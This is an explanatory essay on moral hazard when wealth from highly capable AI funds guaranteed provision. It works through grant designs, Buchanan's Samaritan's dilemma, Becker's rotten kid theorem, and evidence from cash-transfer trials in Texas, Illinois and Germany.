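# Moral hazard when a highly capable AI guarantees provision for everyone

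## What it means to guarantee provision, and how AI comes into it

Moral hazard means taking less care or effort because someone else will bear part of the cost. Economists have long studied it in insurance, welfare policy and banking. It may also matter if highly capable AI creates enough wealth to guarantee everyone a living. Suppose a delivery driver earns $40,000 a year and has $3,000 left over. She could save the money, insure her house against fire, or pay for a course in electrical work. Then her government promises that nobody will go without food, housing or medical care again, and that wealth from AI will fund this. Whether she still saves, insures or trains depends on the terms of the promise and on what she thinks the government will do if she still ends up with nothing.

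In December 2025 the investor Ray Dalio pledged $250 each to about 300,000 American children with "Trump Accounts". The US government pays $1,000 into one of these savings accounts for every child born from 2025 to 2028. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replied that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money" (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says there will be 'no poverty' in the future*). A driver who took that advice and stopped saving might be acting sensibly, or she might be leaving other people to pay her expenses later.

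### Moral hazard and the income effect

Suppose the government pays the driver $20,000 a year whatever she does, and she cuts her week from five days to four, giving up $8,000 in wages. She works less because she is richer, as she might after an inheritance. Economists call this the income effect, meaning a change in behaviour that comes from being richer when the reward for effort stays the same. Her day off doesn't increase what the government pays her, so she isn't exploiting anyone.

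Moral hazard can arise only if a payment depends on her behaviour. If the government would make up part of the lost $8,000, she could take the day off partly at other people's expense. A rough test is whether the provider's bill goes up when she works less or takes less care. The same test works for saving. With a secure $20,000 a year for life, she needs less in emergency savings, and letting them shrink for that reason is an income effect, plus some response to lower risk. It is moral hazard if she lets them shrink because somebody will replenish them.

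Taxes complicate this. If the government raises the $20,000 by taxing wages at 30%, her day off costs it $2,400 in revenue, and the tax itself makes work pay less. A payment funded from something other than wages avoids both problems, which is one reason the source of the money matters. Income effects can still be large enough to worry about, and researchers have measured them in basic income pilots. Some people also think it unfair for people who could work to live without working, and that objection would stand even if no one's incentives had changed.

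### Three promises called "unconditional"

People use "unconditional" for at least three different guarantees.

A flat grant is a fixed payment that does not depend on what the recipient earns, saves or does. Basic income is the familiar example. The Basic Income Earth Network, the charity that published Knight (2026), *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, defines it as a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement.

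An income floor is a promise to top people up to a minimum. The help shrinks as their own means grow, which economists call a claw-back. It is unconditional only in the sense that nobody has to look for work or behave well to get it.

Rescue is help that someone decides to give after a loss, whether or not anyone promised it. Here "unconditional" means the helper does not ask how the person got into trouble.

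The table applies all three to the driver's household if she has no work, a part-time job or her present full-time job. The rescue column assumes that the household gets no regular payment and that a fire does $20,000 of damage to its uninsured house. The rescuer pays whatever the household cannot cover while leaving itself $10,000 to live on.

| Household earns | Income with a flat grant of $20,000 | Income with an income floor of $20,000 | Rescue payment after the fire |
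|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $15,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

Leaving tax aside, the household keeps every dollar it earns under the flat grant. Under the income floor, the part-time job adds nothing to the household's income, since the government cuts its help by the full $15,000. The full-time job pays $40,000 but raises the household's income by only $20,000. A government can cut its help by less than a dollar for each dollar earned, which reduces the penalty for working but extends it to more households. If officials count savings as well as earnings, the driver also has a reason to spend her savings before she applies.

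Rescue mostly affects precaution. Say a fire like this strikes one house in fifty each year, so that a fair insurance premium is $400. The full-time household would bear the whole loss, so the policy is worth its price. The part-time household would bear only $5,000 of the damage, or $100 a year on average, so the policy would cost it four times its expected loss. The household with no earnings would get nothing for its $400. Saving for a fire has the same problem, because the rescuer expects a household to use up its savings first.

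A rescue can have this effect even if nobody announces it. If the driver has watched the government rebuild her neighbours' houses after every fire, she may well expect it to rebuild hers, whatever ministers say. The economist James Buchanan analysed the helper's side of this as a game, which he called the Samaritan's dilemma. In it, a helper who will always help those in need gives them a reason to become or stay needy.

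The three guarantees also overlap in practice. Even if a government pays everyone a flat grant, some people will gamble it away or borrow against it. If the government steps in to help them, it is providing a rescue as well as a grant, and the grant's good incentives last only as long as recipients don't count on being rescued.

### Three roles for AI

In the simplest arrangement, AI creates the wealth and a state distributes it. The driver's incentives are then much the same as if the money came from oil, though the amount may differ, and a tax on AI profits takes nothing from her wages. This role for AI is still mostly a proposal. The nearest working models are funded largely by oil. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point to Alaska's fund, which pays dividends to residents, and Norway's, which helps pay for public services. Economists have suggested several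 ways for a state to obtain AI wealth. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists taxes on computing hardware and on tokens (the units of text that AI models produce), and public funds with stakes in AI companies.

AI can also administer the payments, checking who qualifies and for how much under rules written by people. Software already does parts of this job. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, in the late 2010s, a program spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly over fortnights and raised debts against people whose reports did not match. The program used crude arithmetic, not highly capable AI, and wrongly charged a great many people. No country yet pays all its residents a living income, so a universal guarantee administered by AI remains hypothetical. Insurers put up with some carelessness partly because they cannot watch their customers. An AI administrator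 could matter for moral hazard because it might monitor recipients far more closely than a human caseworker does.

The remaining possibility is that AI is itself the provider, with discretion over whom to help and how much. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined a capitalist economy of AI systems that give resources to humans according to the systems' judgment of what makes sense to reward, a judgment ultimately derived from human values. Unlike a flat grant, this would give people more for doing what the systems chose to reward. Amodei offered this as speculation, alongside a large basic income, and said that all such solutions had "tons of possible problems".

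This role is hypothetical, and the law is one obstacle. An AI could give away its own wealth only if it could own some. Argentina's government has proposed "non-human corporations" that AI agents could run, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, found that the bill still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The bill had not become law by late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void. A government could achieve much the same result without such a law by putting an AI in charge of a relief fund and letting it decide the hard cases. The AI would then be a provider rather than an administrator applying rules, because it could decide what to do for the driver when no rule covered her or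 when the rule was to refuse her.

### Who now proposes what

Musk's "universal high income" is the most generous of the current proposals and the vaguest. Pringle reports that in August 2025 Musk promised everyone the best medical care, food, home and transport. According to The Washington Times (2026), Musk said in April 2026 that federal checks were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, and that they would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce goods far faster than the money supply grew. Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, accepts that this is possible but calls it wishful thinking. By September, Musk was describing universal high income as the most likely outcome, in remarks at the White House reported in Stanciuc's *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (2026).

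It is not clear who would get the checks. "Universal" suggests that everyone would, which would make the checks a flat grant. The Washington Times took Musk to mean payments to Americans who had lost their jobs to AI. If the checks provided a high income but went only to people without jobs, the driver would have a very strong reason to lose her job.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has shifted from cash payments towards shared ownership. According to Knight, Altman told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes his alternative, "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". In April, OpenAI had already proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.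 The company left open where the fund's capital would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, recalls Altman's older suggestion of taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

In June, politicians took up the question of public ownership of AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, contrasts two plans. President Trump and OpenAI discussed a voluntary donation of shares, which industry sources put at 1% to 5% of each company, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory transfer of 50%, with voting rights and board seats. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a July Financial Times report that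 Altman was suggesting 5%. Nobody had settled how a dividend would reach households, and Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for distributing the equity.

At 2026 valuations, neither plan comes close to guaranteeing anyone a living. At the $850 billion valuation that Nolan gives for OpenAI, a 5% stake is worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% a year, the driver would get $5 a year, or $50 under Sanders's 50% stake. Stakes in several companies would multiply these figures, as would fast growth.

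Anthropic's support for basic income is conditional. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that if AI displaces many workers and permanently lowers the demand for labour, a significant fraction of the labour force will probably need long-term income support. It names basic income as one mechanism, funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. The essay also summarises the company's accompanying framework, which matches policies to the level of unemployment. At around 5%, the framework recommends training grants, wage insurance (which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job) and wider access to capital accounts. At 10%, the priority is more generous unemployment insurance. The framework mentions basic income only for unprecedented levels of unemployment, as something the response "might include".

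That ordering matters for moral hazard. In the milder scenarios, help depends on lost earnings while most people can still find jobs. Unemployment insurance pays people while they are out of work, and wage insurance pays them for earning less than before. The flat grant comes later, if at all, when there may be little paid work to turn down.

Trammell and Ho, two researchers at Epoch AI, instead sort the proposals by how much control over capital each gives to citizens. They assume that AGI, meaning AI that can do human work including physical work, has pushed most income towards the owners of capital. With universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the capital only through their votes. Trammell and Ho add that a basic income fixed as a share of a fast-growing economy might as well be called "universal high income", Musk's term. With a sovereign wealth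 fund, the state owns shares and distributes the dividends, so it can act as a shareholder as well as a legislator. Universal basic capital goes further by giving people assets of their own. Universal basic services, meaning free public provision of things like food and housing, also differs from the others in limiting what people can do with the help.

Their scale runs from weak control to strong, and a policy's place on it has little to do with incentives. A basic income and an equal dividend from a fund are both flat grants, so the driver would have the same reasons to work under either. Among services, a fixed food ration is a flat grant in kind, but free medical treatment costs more for people who fall ill, so carelessness about health raises the total cost. Basic capital starts as a flat grant, but if the driver can sell her shares, she may one day have neither shares nor income, which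 again raises the question of whether to rescue her. Trammell and Ho mention that a government might restrict such sales.

The weak end of their scale is what they call a philanthropic equilibrium, in which the owners of the robots happen to keep one another giving to everybody else. They know of nobody who proposes relying on it. An AI provider with full discretion would leave the driver in a similar position. She would own none of the capital that supported her, and she might benefit from learning what leads the provider to give.

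## The Samaritan's dilemma as a game

In James Buchanan's game, a helper decides whether to give and a recipient decides whether to work. *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2025), a reprint of the 1975 essay that introduced the game, presents an "active" and a "passive" version. In the active version, the helper wants to give whether or not the recipient works. In the passive version, the helper would rather keep the money if the recipient can manage alone, but can't bear to see anyone go hungry.

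### A helper who always wants to give

Sescon reproduces Buchanan's payoffs for the active version in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*. The payoffs rank each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the helper's rank first in each cell.

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper does not give | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

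Suppose the helper is a government and the recipient is the delivery driver, who is thinking of dropping most of her shifts. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If she keeps her shifts, the government ranks helping her at 4 and refusing at 2. If she drops them, it ranks helping at 3 and refusing at 1. So it prefers to help her whatever she does, and she can work this out. With help, she ranks keeping the shifts at 3 and dropping them at 4, so she drops them. She would keep them only if she expected no help, because then she ranks keeping them at 2 and dropping them at 1.

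Sescon draws the game in both orders and shows that the result is the same whoever moves first. The driver gets her first choice and the government gets its second. This isn't wasteful in the usual economic sense, since no other cell is better for both players.

### A helper who gives only to the needy

Sescon equates the passive version with hawk-dove, or chicken, a standard game in which each player wants the other to give way. Each player ranks the outcomes as follows:

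| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Helper does not give | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The government's best choice now depends on what the driver does. If she works, it would rather not pay (4 against 3). If she doesn't, it would rather pay than leave her without support (2 against 1). Her ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. In one she works and gets nothing from the government, and in the other she works less and the government supports her.

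The outcome now depends on who moves first. If she gives up her job first, the government gets 2 by paying and 1 by refusing, so it pays. If the government can first make her believe that it won't pay, she gets 2 by working and 1 by not working, so she works. Sescon compares the helper's position to paying a ransom. Rescue after a fire has this passive form, because the government would much rather the driver had bought insurance and pays only because she hasn't.

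### Strategic courage

In the active version, refusing to help always leaves the government worse off in that round. Refusing can benefit the government only by changing what the driver does next. Buchanan called the willingness to accept this short-term loss "strategic courage". As a ProMarket essay on the history of the idea describes it, the helper withholds charity from someone who isn't working, puts up with watching that person suffer, and helps once they make an effort.

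The ranks give only an order, but treating them as amounts illustrates how long the government might take to make up the loss from refusing help. If it keeps helping an idle driver, it gets 3 in every round. If it refuses in the first round, it gets 1, then 4 in each later round if she works and it helps her. Both policies total 9 after three rounds, and refusing once gives the higher total from the fourth round on.

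A single round of refusal is only just enough to deter the driver from idling. If she idles for one round and then works through one round of refusal, she gets 4 and then 2, the same total as the 3 and 3 she would get by working both rounds with the government's help. If she is at all impatient, she will prefer to idle because the 4 comes first. The government therefore has to be ready to refuse for longer, and she has to believe that it will.

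Koboldt's *Rational Samaritans, Strategic Moves, and Rule-Governed Behavior* studies how a helper might change the recipient's incentives in single and repeated games, including when both players are rational and each knows the other is. This is difficult in a repeated game with a known last round. In that round the government has no future behaviour to influence, so it helps. Refusing in the round before can't change what happens in the last one, so it helps then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

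Buchanan saw another route, which was to follow an "ethic of personal responsibility". People would help only those who make an effort, and would do so because it is right, without calculating the returns. Buchanan doubted that modern people were tough enough to take either route. He thought they had become "soft", a word ProMarket quotes, and Sescon reports that he listed growing affluence among the possible reasons.

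The game leaves out people who can't work, and this matters a lot in practice. A government that can't tell them from people who won't work will sometimes show strategic courage by refusing help to someone who has no better choice to make, so that person suffers and nobody's behaviour improves.

### Why altruism alone is not enough

In *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, Dughera and Marciano (2023) put the helper's altruism explicitly into the game and found that it does not produce the dilemma by itself. The helper must also dislike helping someone who makes no effort in return.

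A small calculation shows why. Let the helper's satisfaction equal the recipient's payoff in the active table, minus a cost of 0.5 if the helper gives. Giving then yields the helper 2.5 when the recipient works more and 3.5 when she works less. A purely kind helper thus prefers that she work less, as she does, so there is no dilemma. Now suppose the helper also loses 1.2 from displeasure when it gives to someone who works less. That outcome falls to 2.3, while refusing still yields 2 if she works more and 1 if she works less. The helper's payoffs now rank 2.5, 2.3, 2, 1, the same order of outcomes as in Buchanan's active game.

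Dughera and Marciano also found that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show strategic courage. In the calculation, refusing an idle recipient lowers the helper's payoff by 1.3, from 2.3 to 1. If the helper cares twice as much about the recipient's payoff, refusing lowers the helper's payoff by 4.3, from 6.3 to 2. Their third result is that the dilemma is evolutionarily stable, meaning that if most people play this way, different behavior by a few won't spread.

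With the doubled concern, the displeasure of 1.2 no longer matters much, and the helper's favorite outcome is again the one in which she works less. Marciano (2022), in *Sado-masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, concludes that at levels of altruism where both players are satisfied, the situation is "not a dilemma at all". According to ProMarket, Buchanan would still have objected, because one side makes all the effort. A rich person who happily supports an idle friend with their own money harms nobody. But if a government is happy to do the same with tax revenue, the taxpayers may not be, and a two-player game leaves out their displeasure.

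The finding is limited because the calculation fixes the size of the gift, so the recipient can't get more by being poorer. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, models the passive version with a helper who chooses how much to give and cares only about the gift's cost and the recipient's welfare. Although this helper doesn't object to idleness itself, it ends up worse off if the recipient moves first, because the recipient can raise the gift by working less. So a purely kind provider may have no problem with a fixed payment but a serious one if it adjusts the payment to need.

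### Help that replaces effort and help that adds to it

Sescon adds that the dilemma arises only if help substitutes for the recipient's effort, meaning that she does less when she gets more help. If help complements her effort, so that she does more, the helper has no reason to regret giving.

Sescon gives the example of an undernourished farming household that works four hours a day on a small plot. If food aid just covers its shortfall, the household still works four hours. If the aid is more generous, it may cut its work to two hours. If the household also has four more hectares suitable for livestock and vegetables, a small tractor and some training could make a commercial farm viable, and it might raise its work to eight hours. Without the extra land, it might rent out the tractor and work less.

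Sescon then lists twelve combinations of strategies, some with helpers who give only to people who work and some with recipients who work whatever happens. Only two of the twelve, Buchanan's active and passive games, are Samaritan's dilemmas. In one of the others, the helper gives only if the recipient works, and the recipient works only if the helper gives. Both would like to cooperate, but each may hold back for fear that the other will hold back.

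The distinction between substitutes and complements is useful, but it doesn't by itself identify moral hazard. A Samaritan's dilemma requires that help substitute for effort, but that alone isn't enough. The household that cuts its hours to two after a generous delivery of food may just be richer. If the delivery would have been the same size anyway, the cut is an income effect and leaves the donor no worse off. It becomes a Samaritan's dilemma if the donor sends more food because the household grew less, or if the donor wanted the household to keep working.

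Sescon also studied household data from the Philippines. Transfers, which included remittances and gifts of consumption goods, were associated with fewer hours of work overall, but with more hours among people who already worked a lot. The overall pattern fits the dilemma, but it would also fit relatives sending more to households that were short of work, so it is weak evidence that the transfers caused people to work less.

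### Saving less because help will come

A recipient can also exploit a helper by spending too early. Dijkstra lists Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) and Bruce and Waldman (1990) among the economists who analysed altruism over two periods of life, which allows for saving. A few lines of algebra are enough to show the basic mechanism.

The recipient has 100 now and nothing later, apart from what she saves. The provider has 100 later. There is no interest. When the later period comes, the provider chooses the gift that maximises

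ln(own consumption) + ln(recipient's later consumption),

where ln is the natural logarithm, a common way to express that an extra unit matters less to someone who already has more. The recipient judges her own life in the same way, by ln(consumption now) + ln(consumption later).

If she saves *s* and the provider gives *g*, the provider consumes 100 − *g* and she consumes *s* + *g* later. The provider's sum is largest when these two amounts are equal, so

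*g* = 50 − *s*/2.

Each unit she saves cuts the gift by half a unit. If she saved 20, she would have 80 now and 60 later, which is worse for her than 100 now and 50 later. Comparing sums of logarithms gives the same ranking as comparing products, and 100 × 50 is more than 80 × 60. Saving any other positive amount would also leave her worse off, so she saves nothing and receives 50.

The table sets this outcome beside three others. In the rows with a flat grant, the provider pays it in the later period.

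| Arrangement | Recipient now | Recipient later | Provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue only | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Flat grant of 50, never clawed back | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Flat grant of 25, rescue still available | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Flat grant of 25, no rescue, never clawed back | 62.5 | 62.5 | 75 |

With a flat grant of 50, she knows that she has 150 over her life however much she saves, so she saves 25 and consumes 75 in each period. She prefers this to consuming 100 and then 50 under the rescue. The provider prefers it too, since it pays the same 50 and wants her later consumption to be high. The rescue is therefore wasteful, unlike the active game with its fixed gift, because both sides could do better at no extra cost.

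A flat grant of 25 does not change her behavior if rescue is still available. If she saves nothing, she arrives with 25 while the provider has 75 left, so it gives her another 25. Each unit she saves would still reduce this second payment by half a unit.

A grant as large as the expected rescue therefore needs a promise not to claw it back, and a smaller one usually needs a promise not to rescue. A grant a little below 50 would still work without the second promise, because a recipient who can count on about 42 does slightly better by saving than by spending everything and waiting for a rescue. The break-even grant is about 41.

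### Two promises that are hard to keep

Both promises are time-inconsistent, meaning that the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Under the grant of 50, the recipient enters the later period with 25 in savings, so paying the grant would leave her with 75 and the provider with 50. By its own formula, the provider would now rather pay 37.5, which would leave each of them with 62.5. If she foresees this, she treats the grant as a rescue and saves nothing.

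The provider needs commitment, the ability to fix a future action now and carry it out even when it would then prefer not to. A promise not to claw back the grant is easier to enforce than a promise not to rescue. If the provider claws back the grant, the recipient loses 12.5 and has reason to complain, or to sue if the law gives her a right to the money. If it breaks a promise not to rescue, both she and the provider prefer the result, so the only people left to object are those who pay and perhaps those who saved because they believed the promise.

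A promise not to rescue can also be harsh. With a grant of 25 and no rescue, the recipient gets 62.5 in each period. She would prefer 100 in the first period and 50 in the second, so she would rather the provider broke the promise.

Paying early can take the place of a promise. If the provider borrowed against its later income and gave the recipient 50 at the start, it couldn't take the money back. The recipient would have 150 and would save half. She would then be richer than the provider in the later period, so it would not want to give her more. If she instead spent all 150 at once, the provider would give her only 25 later, which would leave her worse off than saving. People who lack foresight may still spend everything, and the provider would then want to help them.

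The usual remedy is to take the decision away from whoever is tempted to keep helping. Sescon describes two parts, a public commitment to rules on when help will stop and an agent instructed to follow them. The second idea goes back to Buchanan's essay. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, also discuss Buchanan's recommendation of institutions that keep personal involvement out of welfare programmes. An AI could be such an agent if its instructions held firm in hard cases. Human organisations have tried something similar. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* examines an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s, and argues that rules a private charity adopts for itself can reduce the problem.

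A legislature that delegates to a strict administrator solves only part of the problem, because it can usually overrule or replace the administrator and will want to when a sympathetic case reaches the newspapers. Delegation works only to the extent that reversing it is slow or difficult.

### Becker's rotten kid

So far, the helper has done better by acting first and sticking to its decision. Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem, from the 1970s, implies that the helper can do better by acting last. It holds that a selfish child will act in the interest of the whole family if a loving parent makes transfers to the child afterwards.

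Suppose a parent has 100, a child has 20, and the parent likes to even things out. The parent gives 40, and each has 60. Now suppose the child could gain 10 through a scheme that costs the parent 30. If the child goes ahead before the transfer, the parent has 70 and the child 30, and the transfer leaves each with 50. The child would lose 10 by going ahead, and so behaves well. If the parent had given the 40 in advance, the child would have gone ahead and ended with 70, leaving the parent with 30. In *King Lear*, from which Dijkstra takes an epigraph, Lear makes the transfer first, and when he reminds a daughter that he gave her everything, she replies that he took his time about it.

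Dijkstra works out when each piece of advice is right by testing whether the altruist can reach its "first best", the outcome it would choose if it could control everyone's actions.

Moving first achieves this if, on balance, a selfish person's action affects only their own payoff at the margin. The recipient then bears the full effect of her choice, and the altruist has no reason to want a different one. The saving game meets this condition if the provider cares about the recipient's whole life and not only her later years. They have 200 between them, and this provider would most like to divide it equally, with about 66.7 each for itself, for her now and for her later. It can do this by promising a flat grant of 33.3 and no rescue, because she then chooses to save 33.3. If the provider waits, it can no longer change what she consumed earlier, and its gift follows the same formula as before,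 so she spends her 100 at once and gets 50 later.

Moving last works if the selfish person can't change how much the altruist must give up to make that person a little better off. In Becker's family only income matters, so an extra dollar for the child costs the parent a dollar, whatever the child does. Dijkstra shows that the parent's transfer then changes by exactly the amount that the child's action adds to or takes from the parent's income. The child in effect bears any loss to the parent and receives any gain, and so maximises the family's total income.

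The driver values free time as well as money, so she may choose to work less. She then has less money, so each dollar from the government does her more good, and a government that cares about her gives her more. In Dijkstra's version of Buchanan's game, the helper gives less as the recipient works more, so the recipient works less than she would if the gift were fixed. The same is true of saving, because a recipient who spends early enjoys the money and also makes later help more valuable.

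Dijkstra concludes that under the conditions of the Samaritan's dilemma, a government can reach its best outcome only if it can commit in advance, while under those of the rotten kid theorem it can safely decide as it goes along. These results come from a single round of play in which everyone knows everyone else's preferences, but a guarantee of provision would last for decades among people who know much less about each other.

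For such a guarantee, work and saving look more like Buchanan's problem than Becker's. If AI profits fund a flat grant, the driver's hours affect mainly herself, so the government should set the grant in advance and not change it. If a wage tax funds the grant, her day off also reduces revenue, and the condition for moving first no longer holds. Deciding later wouldn't solve this, because she could still make herself look needier. This is another advantage of funding the guarantee from something other than wages.

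Guaranteed provision may harm other people even when its funding does not. *The Optimal Subsidy to Private Transfers Under Moral Hazard* (Chami and Fullenkamp, 2002) models a worker who receives a gift of fixed size and whose effort makes a bad result at work less likely. Employers can't see effort, and they partly insure workers by paying them more than they produce in bad times and less in good times. The gift makes a low wage easier to bear, so the worker tries less hard. The giver spends no more, but the employer loses more. Employers respond by widening the gap between high and low wages, which exposes workers to more risk. If the giver waits to see how things turn out before choosing the gift, effort falls further because the Samaritan's dilemma adds to the effect.

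In Chami and Fullenkamp's simulations, a government should still subsidise private gifts, at any level of altruism, so long as employers cut the low wage by no more than 50 cents for each dollar given. The subsidy should be smaller than it would be if gifts had no effect on effort. A flat grant might similarly make people less careful about whatever their employers or insurers still cover. A government could respond by giving some of its help in kind, or by rewarding effort directly, as an altruist who moves first can do in Dijkstra's framework.

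## What cash with no conditions does to work

Researchers test flat grants by paying people a fixed sum every month and comparing their work with that of similar people who get little or nothing. Any fall in work is an income effect, and it costs other people money only if recipients pay less tax or claim more income-based benefits.

### What theory predicts

Suppose the delivery driver earns $20 an hour and has 4,000 hours a year to divide between work and free time. Suppose also that she wants to make ln(income) + ln(free time) as large as possible. With no help from the government she works 2,000 hours and earns $40,000. If she gets a flat grant of *G* dollars and takes home *w* dollars an hour, her best choice is

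hours worked = 2,000 − *G*/(2*w*).

A grant of $20,000 reduces her work to 1,500 hours. She gives up $10,000 in wages, or 50 cents for each dollar of the grant. If a 30% tax on wages helps to pay for the grant, she cuts a further 210 or so hours, to about 1,290, because an hour off now means giving up only $14 in take-home pay.

Under an income floor of $20,000, small earnings gain the driver nothing, so she will either work full-time for $40,000 or stop working and take $20,000 with twice the free time. On these assumptions she values the two options equally. A driver on $19 an hour would stop working, while one on $21 would carry on as before. Each person who stops adds $20,000 to the government's bill, but the floor is still much cheaper than a flat grant because most people get nothing from it.

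Few people can choose their hours this freely. Cash can also help someone take a job by paying for a car repair or child care. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grant could raise or lower employment when people have to search for jobs and care about more than pay. The grant lets them hold out for a better offer, but it also lets them accept pleasant, badly paid work they would otherwise have to refuse.

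### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

In the most thorough American trial, two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023 and paid 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) compares the two groups. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, with household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty line. The average household income was about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

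Everyone joined on $50 a month, and a lottery later decided who would get $1,000 a month. After two and a half years, 96% were still answering the main survey. The researchers also had college records, credit reports, employers' reports to state unemployment insurance agencies, and time diaries that participants filled in on their phones.

Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes were about $1,800 a year (5%) lower than the control group's. That figure combines several sources. Recipients who gave a single total for the year reported $2,400 less than the controls, but the gap was $1,400 when interviewers went through their income job by job. Employers' records suggested a larger fall in wages than the job-by-job answers did. An earlier version of the paper put the overall fall at $2,000, which is also the figure in University of Chicago Urban Labs' *Cash Rules Everything Around Me* (2025).

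The payments lowered the share of people in work by 4.1 percentage points and cut the average working week by 1.3 hours, counting people with no job as working zero hours. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less, including 16 cents less from the recipient's own income. Both figures are well below the 50 cents in the driver's example, so the formula probably gives free time too much weight.

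Most of the fall came from people leaving their main job or taking longer to find a new one. The average spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the control group, and the payments added 0.8 months. Many low-paid jobs don't offer shorter hours, which may be why people responded by not working at all.

The diaries show that recipients spent the time mainly on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time spent on child care, job search or self-improvement. Recipients with jobs had no better pay or conditions than employed people in the control group. More recipients said they wanted to start a business, but the number who did so did not clearly rise. The payments did not significantly increase the number of degrees either. People in their twenties may have studied a little more, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

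The effects on work grew during the trial and then seemed to shrink towards the end, when recipients looked harder for jobs. After the payments stopped, recipients' employment and earnings were still lower, but the differences were no longer large enough to rule out chance.

This was a moderate income effect, and it cost other people little. The researchers estimate that taxpayers lost about 4 cents for each dollar paid out, mostly in payroll taxes. The loss was small partly because the participants earned little and so paid little tax. Better-off participants reduced their earnings more and pay more tax, so a grant to the whole population would probably lose more tax revenue per dollar paid out.

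### What recipients saved

Recipients spent at least $300 a month more than the control group, according to a summary by Sarah Miller, one of the researchers, and surveys tend to miss some spending. Economists usually assume that people spread a temporary gain over the rest of their lives, and recipients knew when the payments would stop. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that recipients who spread the money this way would have saved about 90% of it and spent about $95 a month more than the control group.

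Recipients' assets grew modestly, but so did their debts, and their net worth hardly changed. University of Chicago Urban Labs estimates the extra debt at about $1,800, mostly car loans. Credit scores improved, but recipients fell behind on loans and went bankrupt as often as the control group. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues conclude in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (2024) that large temporary payments may not lastingly improve the finances of young people on low incomes.

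A government therefore can't count on people like these to build up a reserve from monthly payments. A participant who lost her job after the trial would have had little more to fall back on than if she had never taken part. The trial can't show whether participants spent the money because they expected to be rescued, which would be moral hazard, or because they had urgent uses for it, as young people on low incomes often do.

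Recipients in the trial spent nearly all of the money as it arrived, so the fall in earnings of 16 cents per dollar may be closer to the effect of a permanent grant than if they had saved most of it. In that case, their earnings would have fallen in response to a small rise in spending, and a permanent $1,000 a month might have reduced work far more.

### Germany and Finland

A German trial paid people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, using money from Mein Grundeinkommen, a charity that relies on small donations. About two million people applied. The researchers selected people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on modest incomes, sorted them into groups of 32 similar people, and drew two from each group to receive the money. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports 122 recipients. Bernhard and colleagues analysed 107 of them and a comparison group of 1,580.

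The table sets the results beside those from Texas and Illinois. The figures after "±" are approximate 95% margins of error.

| | Texas and Illinois | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients and comparison group | 1,000 and 2,000 | 107 and 1,580 |
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| Change in share employed, in points | −4.1 (±3.3) | −0.3 (±4.9) |
| Change in weekly hours | −1.3 (±1.2) | −1.3 (±2.0) |
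| Public revenue lost, as share of payment | about 4% | about 7.5%, possibly zero |

The estimated fall in working hours in the German trial is the same as in the American trial, although WU Vienna's *Empirical Research*, a web page from one of the universities involved, describes the German recipients as hardly changing their working lives at all. The German trial had so few recipients that this fall could be due to chance, but also too few to rule out a fall in employment as large as the one in Texas and Illinois. Social security records also suggest that full-time employment fell by five percentage points, a result just short of the usual standard for significance. The two trials' results are therefore much more alike than their headlines. The best reading of the German results is that few people gave up work and some may have moved to part-time jobs.

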